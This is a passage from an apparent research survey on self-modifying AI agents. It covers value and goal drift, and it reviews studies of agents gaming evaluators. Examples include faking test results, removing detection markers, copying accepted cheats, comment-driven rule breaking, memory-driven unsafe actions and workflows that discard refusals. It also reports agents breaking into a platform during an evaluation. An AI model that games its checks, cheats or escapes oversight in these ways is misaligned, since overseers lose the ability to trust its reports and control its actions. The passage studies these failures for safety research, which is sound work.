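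The argument for goal preservation is most informative about a single agent that makes all its own edits and overwrites its old code, because no selection among versions occurs. Whether such an agent keeps its goals depends mainly on how it evaluates the future and how well it foresees the effects of its edits. Current language models have no known utility function from which to predict this, so researchers have to test it experimentally.

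## What happens to goals and values when models may rewrite them

In the most direct experiment so far, Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and tools to change it. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or declare its prompt good enough and finish.

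In each run, the model received one of three instructions: use the tools however it liked, with no set goal; make itself happier; or make itself better by whatever standard it chose. All three explicitly allowed it to stop. Each model had three runs per instruction, for a total of 54, with a limit of 20 rounds per run. The foundation models stayed the same, so a version inherited only its parent's prompt and a short message explaining the latest change.

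### When models stopped

Both of Anthropic's Claude models stopped in all nine of their runs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stopped in one of nine.

| Model | Stopped with no goal set | Stopped when told to become happier | Stopped when told to improve | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
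| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and less on the instruction. This is true of the Claude models and GPT-4o, but Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 always stopped when they had no goal and rarely or never stopped when told to improve. With three runs per combination of model and instruction, one different outcome would change a stopping rate by 33 percentage points.

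The models that kept making changes did so in different ways. Grok-4 added a word or two to a list of virtues and described the result as a major advance. Gemini-3 Pro invented a series of characters, each criticising the one before, and in one run it became "The Gardener" four times in 20 rounds. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs by hand to see whether the model would eventually stop, but it was still making changes after 101 rounds. Its prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, although about 30% of the distinct words were new each time. In round 50 it kept the same eight sections, replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and reported a significant improvement.

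Willingness to reject drafts seems to help a model stop, but the link is loose. Gemini-3 Pro rejected far more drafts than Grok-4 but stopped less often. Part of the link is automatic, because when a model tries a last draft and then stops, the unused draft counts as a rejection. The Claude models also tested more thoroughly than the OpenAI models, holding 14 to 18 conversations per round compared with fewer than three.

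Most self-modifying systems do not let the agent decide when to stop. According to *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026), they usually run for a fixed number of rounds or until the budget is gone, even if the changes have stopped helping. One alternative is to stop when the edits become small. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests this for writing, after finding that GPT-5.5 made most of its changes to scientific abstracts in the first few revisions. This rule would have ended Grok-4's improvement runs early, but it probably would not have stopped GPT-4o, which kept heavily rewording its prompt for no obvious purpose.

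### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov checked a sample of changes made under the instruction to improve. The model answered one of its own test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. Then, using the old prompt, it judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

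| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' successes came from their first prompt, which replaced an empty one. Even that step was unreliable across the five models, with the first prompt doing better than no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and worse in 5. The test provides almost no evidence about the Claude models' later changes because there were so few.

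GPT-4o's two verdicts disagreed on all 20 changes, which Stroganov interprets as showing that the changes made no noticeable difference. But if GPT-4o had chosen at random, its verdicts would have agreed about half the time, and the chance of 20 disagreements would be about one in a million, so it was evidently choosing by position. It may have done this because the answers were nearly equal, or because it has a bias strong enough to hide real differences. A different model as judge could settle the question, but the only other judge was GPT-4o without a prompt.

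GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and it tended to choose the shorter, more focused answers from its older prompts, by 8 to 3. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that its changes did harm. The evidence that the models tested themselves poorly is clearer. None of their 631 notes and explanations mentions that a difference between two single answers might be due to luck.

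### The values in the prompts

For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in the final prompts of at least five of its nine runs, usually from the first round. A keyword search of the 134 prompts written with no goal set found no language about domination, deception or seeking power.

The prompts were less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. One of Sonnet 4.5's runs ended with the prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but Sonnet 4.5 found no loss of ability in more than 15 tests. A trained model can be helpful without being told to be, so removing a value from the prompt may not remove it from the model's behaviour.

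When models were instructed to become happier, their prompts focused less on the user. On average, 99% of a run's prompts mentioned the user when the model was trying to improve, compared with 31% when it was trying to become happier. In 8 of the 18 happiness runs, the final prompt described the model's own state and gave the user no role. None of the models explicitly pursued happiness when they had no assigned goal.

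Much of what the models wrote probably came from their training. Stroganov asked five of them about their values outside the experiment, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The differences in similarity were small, between 0.03 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Since every run began with an empty prompt, the study cannot show whether a model would keep values that someone else had given it. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) tested this with 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent started with a written character, from deeply helpful to ruthless, and had to find water to survive. After enough important events, it could revise its stated values and moral boundaries. In runs of 40 steps, only one to five of the 25 agents changed anything, depending on how often they had the opportunity.

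In nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. For example, one agent wrote that it would not "rationalize inaction as strategy". A few of the ruthless agents added rules that protected others. Ng and colleagues cannot tell whether hardship, the request to compare old and new characters, or the model's training caused these additions. They also note that a changed self-description does not show that an agent acts differently.

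### Value statements and what an agent builds

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) measured how written values affect an agent's work. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. It kept its code, tools and notes between sessions but had no memory of earlier conversations. At the start of each session, it read a value statement of about 135 words and chose the change that best served those values.

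The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges four broad types in two opposing pairs. "Openness" was an instruction to prefer bold changes and treat nothing as finished, while "conservation" was an instruction to take small, well-tested steps and stop once a problem was solved. "Enhancement" was about beating existing records, and "transcendence" was about the good of everyone the work affects. For comparison, some agents read that they had no values, and others read a placebo text about birdsong and afternoon light. Each version had ten runs on each of six tasks.

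Liang and colleagues report differences as Cliff's delta, the chance that a run from one group scores higher than a run from another, minus the chance that it scores lower. Over all six tasks, openness had a delta of +0.38 compared with runs given no values, and conservation had −0.27. Enhancement and the placebo made no clear difference, while transcendence lowered scores slightly. The effects depended on the task and the model. Openness did not help in the number game 2048, and on one task its advantage over conservation disappeared when a weaker model replaced Opus 5.

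The largest effect was on a programming-contest problem in which the agent draws a fishing net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. All ten openness runs scored higher than all ten conservation runs. Every conservation agent kept a method that divides the sea into columns, while every openness agent replaced it with a more flexible search. Stopping early can therefore be a mistake when a task still has room for improvement, even though it seemed sensible in Stroganov's experiment.

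#### When the agent could revise its values

In the main experiment, the controlling program restored the original value statement before every session. In a further experiment on the fishing problem, the agent could edit the statement and carry the changes forward, but its safety rules stayed fixed.

| Starting values | Average score with fixed values | Average score with revisable values |
|---|---|---|
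| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When agents could revise their values, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages shrank from about 60,400 to 20,400. Conservation agents did better and openness agents did worse. The average over all six groups fell by less than half a percent.

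In a preliminary reading, most revised statements had become specific to the task and several times longer. This might explain the narrowing even if the agents' values did not change. If an agent adds several hundred words about fishing nets, the original 135 words may have less influence even if they all remain. Liang and colleagues compared the scores but did not measure whether the statements themselves had become more alike.

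Rewording a value can also change its effect. When the openness statement was rewritten as strict rules or as outcomes to maximise, with the same priorities, the average score fell by about 11,000 to 12,000 points. The new versions were about 40 words longer, so length may have contributed. Even so, an agent that rewrites its values while trying to preserve their meaning may change how it works.

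### Stated and enacted values

Liang and colleagues' results show that a written value can change what an agent does, but a model's account of its values may still be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers about themselves had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. The models seem to know roughly how AI systems behave but little about how they differ from one another.

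Asking a model to reason about its values first may not do much to help it follow them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios and found that the two still differed when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. This suggests testing what each version of a self-modifying agent does, as well as reading what it has written about itself.

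An agent's behaviour can also stay partly changed after its original self-description is restored. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, replaced a description that asked an agent to be careful with one that asked it to be quick and decisive. The agent then stored memories of conversations in which users had rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam later restored the careful description but left the memories. A second model rated how decisive the agent's answers were. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so 3.4 of the 5.0 points gained, or 68%, remained.

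The experiment was small, with five test tasks and models from one developer. The agent may also have been following user preferences it remembered, without any deeper change in its values. This distinction may matter little in practice, because a developer who checked only the agent's self-description would have found it back to normal.

### Goals inherited from another agent's record

An agent can also abandon its goal without rewriting anything. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions. Meanwhile, the agents received news and messages urging them to protect the environment. Drift at each step was

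D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

where S is the money in shares that fit the goal, M the money in shares that do not, and B the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, D is simply the share of money in the wrong place, so a fund with 30% in the wrong shares has a drift of 0.3.

Over 30 steps, the older model GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the seven newer models and variants drifted very little. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

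In a harder version, the agent was instructed to reduce emissions first and switch to profit once it had reached a target. When the inherited record covered a first phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The other models often put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell their old shares. In a similar run without an inherited record, Qwen3-235B identified its old shares as poor performers but kept them because it had no instruction to sell. An agent with the right goal may therefore still inherit the results of earlier decisions that it has to undo.

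Successive versions in a self-modifying lineage usually run on the same model, so the most comparable test is one in which each model continued its own record. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A long record can therefore keep an agent behaving as before even when its written goal changes. This would protect a lineage from a bad edit to its goals but also make a bad habit harder to correct.

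Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift when agents had to sort emergency room patients by insurance status. Most models recovered fully on this task, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. How much drift agents inherit from a record therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

### Constraints that agents abandon more readily

Agents can be argued out of some instructions more easily than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. The pairs were utility and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. For instance, an agent told to pass on users' data without anonymising it would find warnings about privacy law. The researchers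 ran each combination ten times, with the tasks in random order.

When the rule favoured efficiency, GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run to add security checks. It hardly ever gave up security for efficiency. After comments about privacy, it also went from never violating a rule favouring utility to almost always violating it. Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise gave up utility for privacy, but it kept following its efficiency rule. Grok Code Fast 1 instead sometimes gave up privacy for utility, exporting personal data after reading that anonymising it made predictions less accurate.

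Saebo and colleagues attribute the pattern to values the models learned in training, though they tested only three pairs of values in small, somewhat artificial projects. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise in violations. But the agents had read more comments by the end, so the study does not separate the effect of a long conversation from that of repeated persuasion.

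Many of these violations made the code safer, and a developer might welcome them. But the same weakness would let anyone who can add a comment to the code override the agent's instructions. An agent that edits its own code also reads comments left by earlier versions, and those comments could influence it in the same way.

### From short runs to long lineages

Apart from GPT-4o's 101 rounds, these studies give little evidence about long series of rewrites. Stroganov's other runs ended after 20 rounds or fewer, and Liang and colleagues' after 15 sessions. Ng and colleagues let some runs last up to 300 steps, but the longest example they describe is an agent that revised its character five times. A result that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 gives one reason to expect longer lineages to look different, and *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies it to language models. In a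 chain of learners, each learns from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. If all of them reason by Bayes' rule and start with the same assumptions, the chain eventually reflects those assumptions, whatever the first learner was taught. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to find out what a model assumes.

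By analogy, a value statement that one model keeps rewriting may slowly turn into the statement it would have written anyway. Agents copy most of their text exactly, so this could take a long time. Suppose a statement puts either caution or speed first, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of changing caution to speed and a 3% chance of changing speed to caution. The share of lineages that put speed first would be:

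| Rewrites | Lineages that started with caution | Lineages that started with speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11% | 66% |
| 50 | 22% | 35% |
| 100 | 25% | 26% |

The starting values would seem to matter a great deal in an experiment with 15 rewrites, but they would hardly matter after 100. Stroganov's final prompts resemble the models' ordinary answers, and GPT-5 mini drifted towards security, both of which are consistent with this pattern. If the pattern holds, the values of a long lineage may depend more on the foundation model than on the first version's instructions.

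Short runs also provide little evidence about rare changes. If each rewrite had a 2.2% chance of introducing a harmful goal, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 134 prompts. At the same 2.2% rate, 89% of lineages with 100 rewrites would acquire such a goal at least once. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats prompts from the same run as independent, which they are not.

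Low drift in individual agents can also hide a change in the population. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that, by its stricter measure, only 1.9% to 6.4% of simulated people changed their values during conversations, but the population's values differed systematically from the intended ones. The measure used each person's first two conversations as the baseline, so it could not detect departures that had already happened by then.

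None of these experiments selected among competing versions, so they provide evidence only about the transmission term of the Price equation. Liang and colleagues' fixed-value runs suggest how much selection could add. On the fishing problem, an outer loop that chose parents by score would have favoured openness over conservation every time, even if the model tended to rewrite its values towards caution.

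## How safe behaviour is lost over repeated self-modification

Agents can lose a safe behaviour in two ways, which correspond to the two terms of the Price equation and need different remedies. Versions without the behaviour may produce more children than versions with it, or the edits that produce a child from its parent may damage the behaviour.

### Gaming the evaluator

Selection favours versions that score well on the evaluator, so a version is more likely to become a parent even if it scores well without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure. Scoring well in this way is evaluation gaming, which machine-learning researchers usually call reward hacking.

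Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to correct a fault in its own agents, which sometimes reported running tests on their code when they had run none, and made up the results. The researchers scored each version on how well it avoided these hallucinations, using a detector that relied on markers of tool use in the agent's log. One lineage hallucinated less and reached a score of 1.67. Another version gamed the score, getting a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers against its instructions. Agents did this kind of gaming more often when they could see the checking code.

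How much cheating helps a lineage depends on how well the version would have scored honestly. Suppose the outer loop applied the DGM's usual parent-selection rule to these scores, expressed as shares of the maximum, 2.0. A version that honestly earned 50% would almost double its selection weight by cheating to reach 95%, while one that honestly earned 83.5% (a score of 1.67) would gain only about 2%. The rule excludes perfect scorers, so the version that scored 2.0 could not have become a parent, but one that cheated and scored slightly lower could.

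A program that changed its own rules was gaming its evaluator more than 40 years ago. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a program that invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and raised a heuristic's score when it helped to make a valuable discovery. One new heuristic's score quickly rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's heuristics could change the program's code, including any safeguards in it, so Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where they could not change it.

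Evolution can produce the same result without an editor that understands the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To stop them from evolving to replicate faster, Ofria had his system test every mutant in isolation and remove it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a while, then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating when they received them.

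Ofria then made the test's inputs the same mixture as in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and afterwards it could replicate faster than its competitors. The test had been removing organisms that replicated fast during it, which left more room for those that replicated fast only outside it.

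Unlike these organisms, an editor built on a language model can read the detector's code and find a weakness in one step, where blind mutation might need many generations. This may be why hiding the checking code reduced gaming in the DGM.

### Traits that spread through reinforcement learning

Developers also select for traits when they train foundation models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A self-modifying agent starts with the tendencies this training gave its foundation model, and it can add new ones if it retrains that model.

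Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, asks why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make them do so. A simplified case, which leaves out much of what happens in real training, shows how such a pressure works. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers have a trait, such as flattering the grader. These answers earn an average reward of r₁, the other answers earn r₀, and the average over all answers is r̄. If training makes each answer more or less frequent in proportion to its reward, the share with the trait changes by

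Δp = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄

The numerator is the covariance between having the trait and earning reward, so this is the selection term of the Price equation, with reward replacing number of children. If 10% of answers flatter the grader and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.5, then the mean reward r̄ is 0.53 and the share of flattering answers rises to about 15% in one round. If no answer has a trait, its share p is zero and it cannot spread, however much reward it would earn.

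Real training adjusts a model's weights, so rewarding one answer also changes how the model answers other questions. A trait that works in many settings therefore gets more reinforcement than one that works in a single setting. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that suits one kind of task has 100 opportunities to earn a reward, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000.

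The Apollo framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward for its own sake. The post *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis and gives a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough.

Experiments on real models have produced conflicting results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favoured. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers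 published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on details of its training.

Developers often add more kinds of task to the evaluator so that versions cannot succeed by fitting a few tests. This makes narrow tricks less effective. But if the prediction also holds for archives of agents, adding tests with similar weaknesses could make a general habit of gaming tests more effective.

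Letting the agent judge itself does not solve the problem of a faulty evaluator. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model reward each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The 60 training runs began with the same model but led to different behaviour. In some, the model claimed to have feelings, and in one it announced that its answer was a complete draft worth full marks. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but it illustrates how little such a score constrains behaviour. Even before training, the model gave itself a 9 in 42 of the 71 grading responses that named a single reward.

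### Cheating that spreads by example

A version can pick up a cheat from another lineage as well as from its parent. Group-Evolving Agents and population-centred evolution show the editor the work of versions in other lineages, so a cheat that one version discovers can spread to the rest.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily agents copy such tricks. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent typically made its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

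Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

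Agents also cheated without seeing an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, seemingly because their instructions said that programs which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read this sentence, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. An editor that knows how the outer loop scores versions has much the same information as the agents that read the sentence.

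#### Rejected cheats

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

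Vaid suggests two explanations. The first is that agents may treat the label as permission, and in their written reasoning they often cited past acceptance as grounds for copying. The second is that the code shows a way to pass the test, and no honest program passes it. This could explain why agents copied cheats that they knew the reviewer had rejected. The second explanation matters more for an archive, because other versions can still learn a cheat if the outer loop discards the version that used it but leaves its code or test logs where editors can read them.

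Warnings from honest agents worked mainly when they arrived early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted. After two warnings about an unlabelled cheat, 2 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 61 of 80 when nobody objected.

#### How far the cheating spread

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round on Vaid's instructions, and no program carried a label. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the choice of problem strongly affected whether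 cheating could spread.

Successive versions of one agent are more like a person reading their own old notes than like a team. Vaid found that 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's work. But the habit of cheating passed on poorly through written notes. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A cheat may therefore survive better in a lineage as inherited code than as a habit in the agent's memory.

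The spread of cheating counts as transmission if the population consists of agents, because these agents had no children. It counts as selection if the population consists of programs, because a cheating program left more copies when it was accepted.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which shows that copying such a cheat is not inevitable. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the model version and the task.

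### Losses when one agent changes itself

A single agent that overwrites its old state can lose safe behaviour without competition between versions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this by letting agents improve at ordinary tasks and measuring their safety before and after. They looked for harmful changes, which they call "misevolution", in the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the results).

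| Part changed | Measure | Before | After | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of coding strategies | Refusals to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past cases | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools from the internet | Refusals of malicious projects | No earlier version | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

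The rows come from different models and tests, so they do not show which part of an agent is the most dangerous to change.

#### Retraining the model

In Absolute-Zero, a method for training without outside data, a model invents programming tasks and learns from trying to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained this way, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on planning tasks generated by another system, AgentGen. Every model became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers trained two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually.

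SEAgent, an agent that operates computers, learned from tasks built around its own recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing links, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked the links. This loss resembles the catastrophic forgetting that other kinds of retraining cause.

A short round of safety training after the self-training restored only part of the safe behaviour that the Absolute-Zero model had lost. A lineage that keeps retraining itself would need this step repeatedly, which adds more training to every update.

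#### Accumulating memory

The second row of the table is for a coding agent running on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Over three rounds of SWE-bench tasks, the agent summarised its successful strategies and read the summaries before each new task. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell by 45 percentage points. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the requests it no longer refused still did not produce working harmful code.

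The foundation model was the same before and after, so the loss of safe behaviour came from what the agent read. Advice on finishing programming tasks may lead the agent to treat every request as a task to finish. The experiment compared having the strategies with having nothing, so it does not establish whether any long text about programming would have had a similar effect.

In the study in the third row, seven models read records of earlier cases, with the ratings users had given, and then handled a new case. The researchers wrote 40 of these cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the models did anything unsafe without this memory, but with it they often repeated whatever had earned high ratings. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply, because it had learned that reassurance pleased its patients.

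This is evaluation gaming inside an agent's memory, where past ratings serve as the evaluator. It can begin suddenly. In a simulation of 100 conversations with customers, the agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds but was much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers tested the agent with only ten questions each time, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

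Telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, and to decide for themselves, reduced both problems. The coding agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 points, and this instruction recovered 12.5 of them.

#### Making and importing tools

To test tools that agents make for themselves, Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and the agent could save a tool for it. The second looked the same but carried a risk, such as an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite part of the system. Across 25 pairs and eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these cases the tool had a weakness, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

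An agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes, so these figures do not prove that reuse made the agents less safe. Reuse does make mistakes last longer, because a weak tool that a version saves will pass to all its descendants unless one of them replaces it. As long as the evaluator includes no malicious archives, selection does not penalise the weakness. The researchers recommend scanning new tools for weaknesses and having a second model check each reuse, but did not test either measure.

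Agents did worse with tools built from outside code. The researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the samples, and the worst two refused one each. Telling agents to assess a project's safety before using it raised the refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0% for the best model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could evidently detect much of the malicious code when told to check. Agents told to check may also reject more harmless projects, which these refusal rates do not measure.

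#### Changing the workflow

The last row covers AFlow, which searches for better ways to combine calls to a model. It started from a workflow with a single call and tried 20 changes, scoring each on simple programming problems. The best workflow made three separate attempts at a task and had the model combine them into one answer. Nothing in that workflow concerned safety, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

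The way the final step selects among the three attempts can account for most of this. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step chooses any real answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If the attempts are independent, that happens in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. The model may have refused as often as before, while the workflow discarded most of its refusals. Shao and colleagues also found that the final step tended to select more detailed answers, which made the harmful ones worse. Adding an instruction to pay attention to safety in that step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

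AFlow chose among candidate workflows by their scores, so selection played a part here too. Making three attempts instead of one raises the chance of solving a programming problem and, for the same reason, the chance of getting past a refusal. The best DGM version on SWE-bench also chose among several attempts, so it may carry the same risk.

### Staged experiments and real agents

Researchers arranged many of these failures. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used problems that nobody could solve honestly. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories for the 40 cases and inserted the malicious code. Percentages from such tests measure how agents respond to a trap, but give little evidence of how often they will meet one. Estimating the overall risk requires both numbers. If an agent copies an accepted cheat 94% of the time but only one archive in a thousand contains one, agents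 will rarely cheat this way.

Some of these results arose without a setup designed to produce them. The coding agent lost its refusals after summarising its own work on a standard benchmark, and AFlow used its published method on ordinary programming problems. A third of Vaid's team members cheated before any of them had seen an example of cheating, though the faulty test gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat. The DGM version that removed the markers also came from a normal run, in which the researchers wanted honest agents.

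Another reason for caution is that the models in Shao and colleagues' experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The choice of model also matters, since Opus 5.5 resisted a temptation that almost every gpt-5.6-luna agent gave in to. But a better model does not fix a workflow that discards refusals, and newer systems still game evaluations under less artificial conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The incident is evidence of this motive, but it does not show how the motive would spread through an archive, because these agents were not selecting among modified versions of themselves.

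### Scoring safety as well as ability

The same loop that favours unsafe versions could favour safe ones if the evaluator scored safety. The DGM's hallucination experiment supports this, since one lineage became more honest when honesty raised its score. But selection acts on the measured trait, and the version that removed the markers used to detect hallucinations scored higher for honesty than any honest version.

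Inspection can change this balance. Suppose that a cheating version scores 2.0 if undetected and 0 if caught, while an honest one scores 1.67. Cheating then gives a higher average score only if the chance of being caught is below 16.5%, so a version that could choose would do better by being honest even if the checks were fairly unreliable. But an archive selects versions by their individual scores, not by the average for all cheaters. If 20 versions cheat and inspectors catch 19, the remaining one still has the highest score in the archive and may produce its own lineage.

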